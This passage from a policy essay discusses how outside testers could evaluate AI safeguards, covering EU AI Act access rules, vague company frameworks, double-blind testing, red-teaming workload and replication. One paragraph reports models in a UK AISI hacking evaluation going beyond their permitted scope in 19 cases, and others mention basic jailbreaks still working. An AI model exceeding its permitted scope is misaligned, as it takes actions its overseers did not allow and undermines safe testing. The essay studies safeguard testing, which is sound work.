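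A framework may promise tests of safeguards, but that doesn't give outside researchers a frozen copy of the system or a way to switch off its filters. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself and request access to it. The article covers the model and doesn't mention testing a product's defences one by one. The Commission might examine some of those defences while investigating a risk, but independent researchers don't get the same access.

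Companies' commitments in their frameworks are often vague. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, and the scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Phrases such as "may consider" left many decisions to the company. The scores cover only written commitments as of 2025, so a company's practice could be better or worse. But a fine for breaking a framework is a weak incentive if the company's commitments in it are not specific.

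### Objections to special access

Developers worry that outsiders will expose their safeguards or models. OpenAI and Anthropic still shared sensitive details with government testers, so confidentiality doesn't have to prevent such tests, but it does limit who can run them. A company can work more easily with a security-cleared team at a national institute than with 20 university groups, but readers then have to trust the institute's account.

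Tests can also be dangerous, since switching off a filter to reduce uncertainty removes a protection. OpenAI reports that models in a UK AISI evaluation begun in July 2026 went beyond the permitted scope in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. The evaluation measured hacking ability, not safeguards, but it illustrates the risk of giving capable models freedom to act during tests. UK AISI announced changes to the security of its evaluations in October 2026.

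If the developer sees every attack, it may patch those attacks without making the system more robust overall. Suppose testers find 12 attacks, report six and keep six back. If all six reported attacks fail after the repairs but five of the others still work, the developer hasn't fixed the underlying weakness. Keeping attacks back leaves users exposed, so testers should do it only briefly or on a frozen copy that the public can't use.

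In a double-blind arrangement, a neutral operator could run the tester's attacks on the developer's system so that the developer doesn't see the attacks and the tester doesn't learn the system's secrets. This would protect a private attack set and work well for producing a final score. It would work much less well for finding weaknesses, because the testers would lose the classifier scores and design details that UK AISI and Anthropic found so useful.

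Cooperation also takes a lot of work. Anthropic had daily contact with the institutes at critical times, and OpenAI built special configurations for them. Adaptive tests add to the work because each combination of components needs its own search. If each search takes an expert seven hours, a system with five components takes 42 hours to test in full and with each component removed in turn, and 224 hours to test in every combination. A developer could reduce this work by using fixed attacks for most combinations and saving expert searches for the few that matter most.

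Testers' dependence on the developer's goodwill is harder to fix. A company can decline a test, limit its scope, or invite testers only to its best-defended product. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, but since it didn't name the systems, their developers faced little public pressure to improve. Institutes could agree with developers before a test that they will publish the configuration tested, the effort spent and the result, whatever it is, after a fixed period for repairs.

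Other researchers still couldn't repeat the test without the same access. A developer could partly solve this by storing the frozen copy, with its filters and switches, and letting a second institute test it independently. If the first team needed seven hours to break the system and the second needed 20 minutes, readers would learn that the first result depended more on the team than on the strength of the defence.
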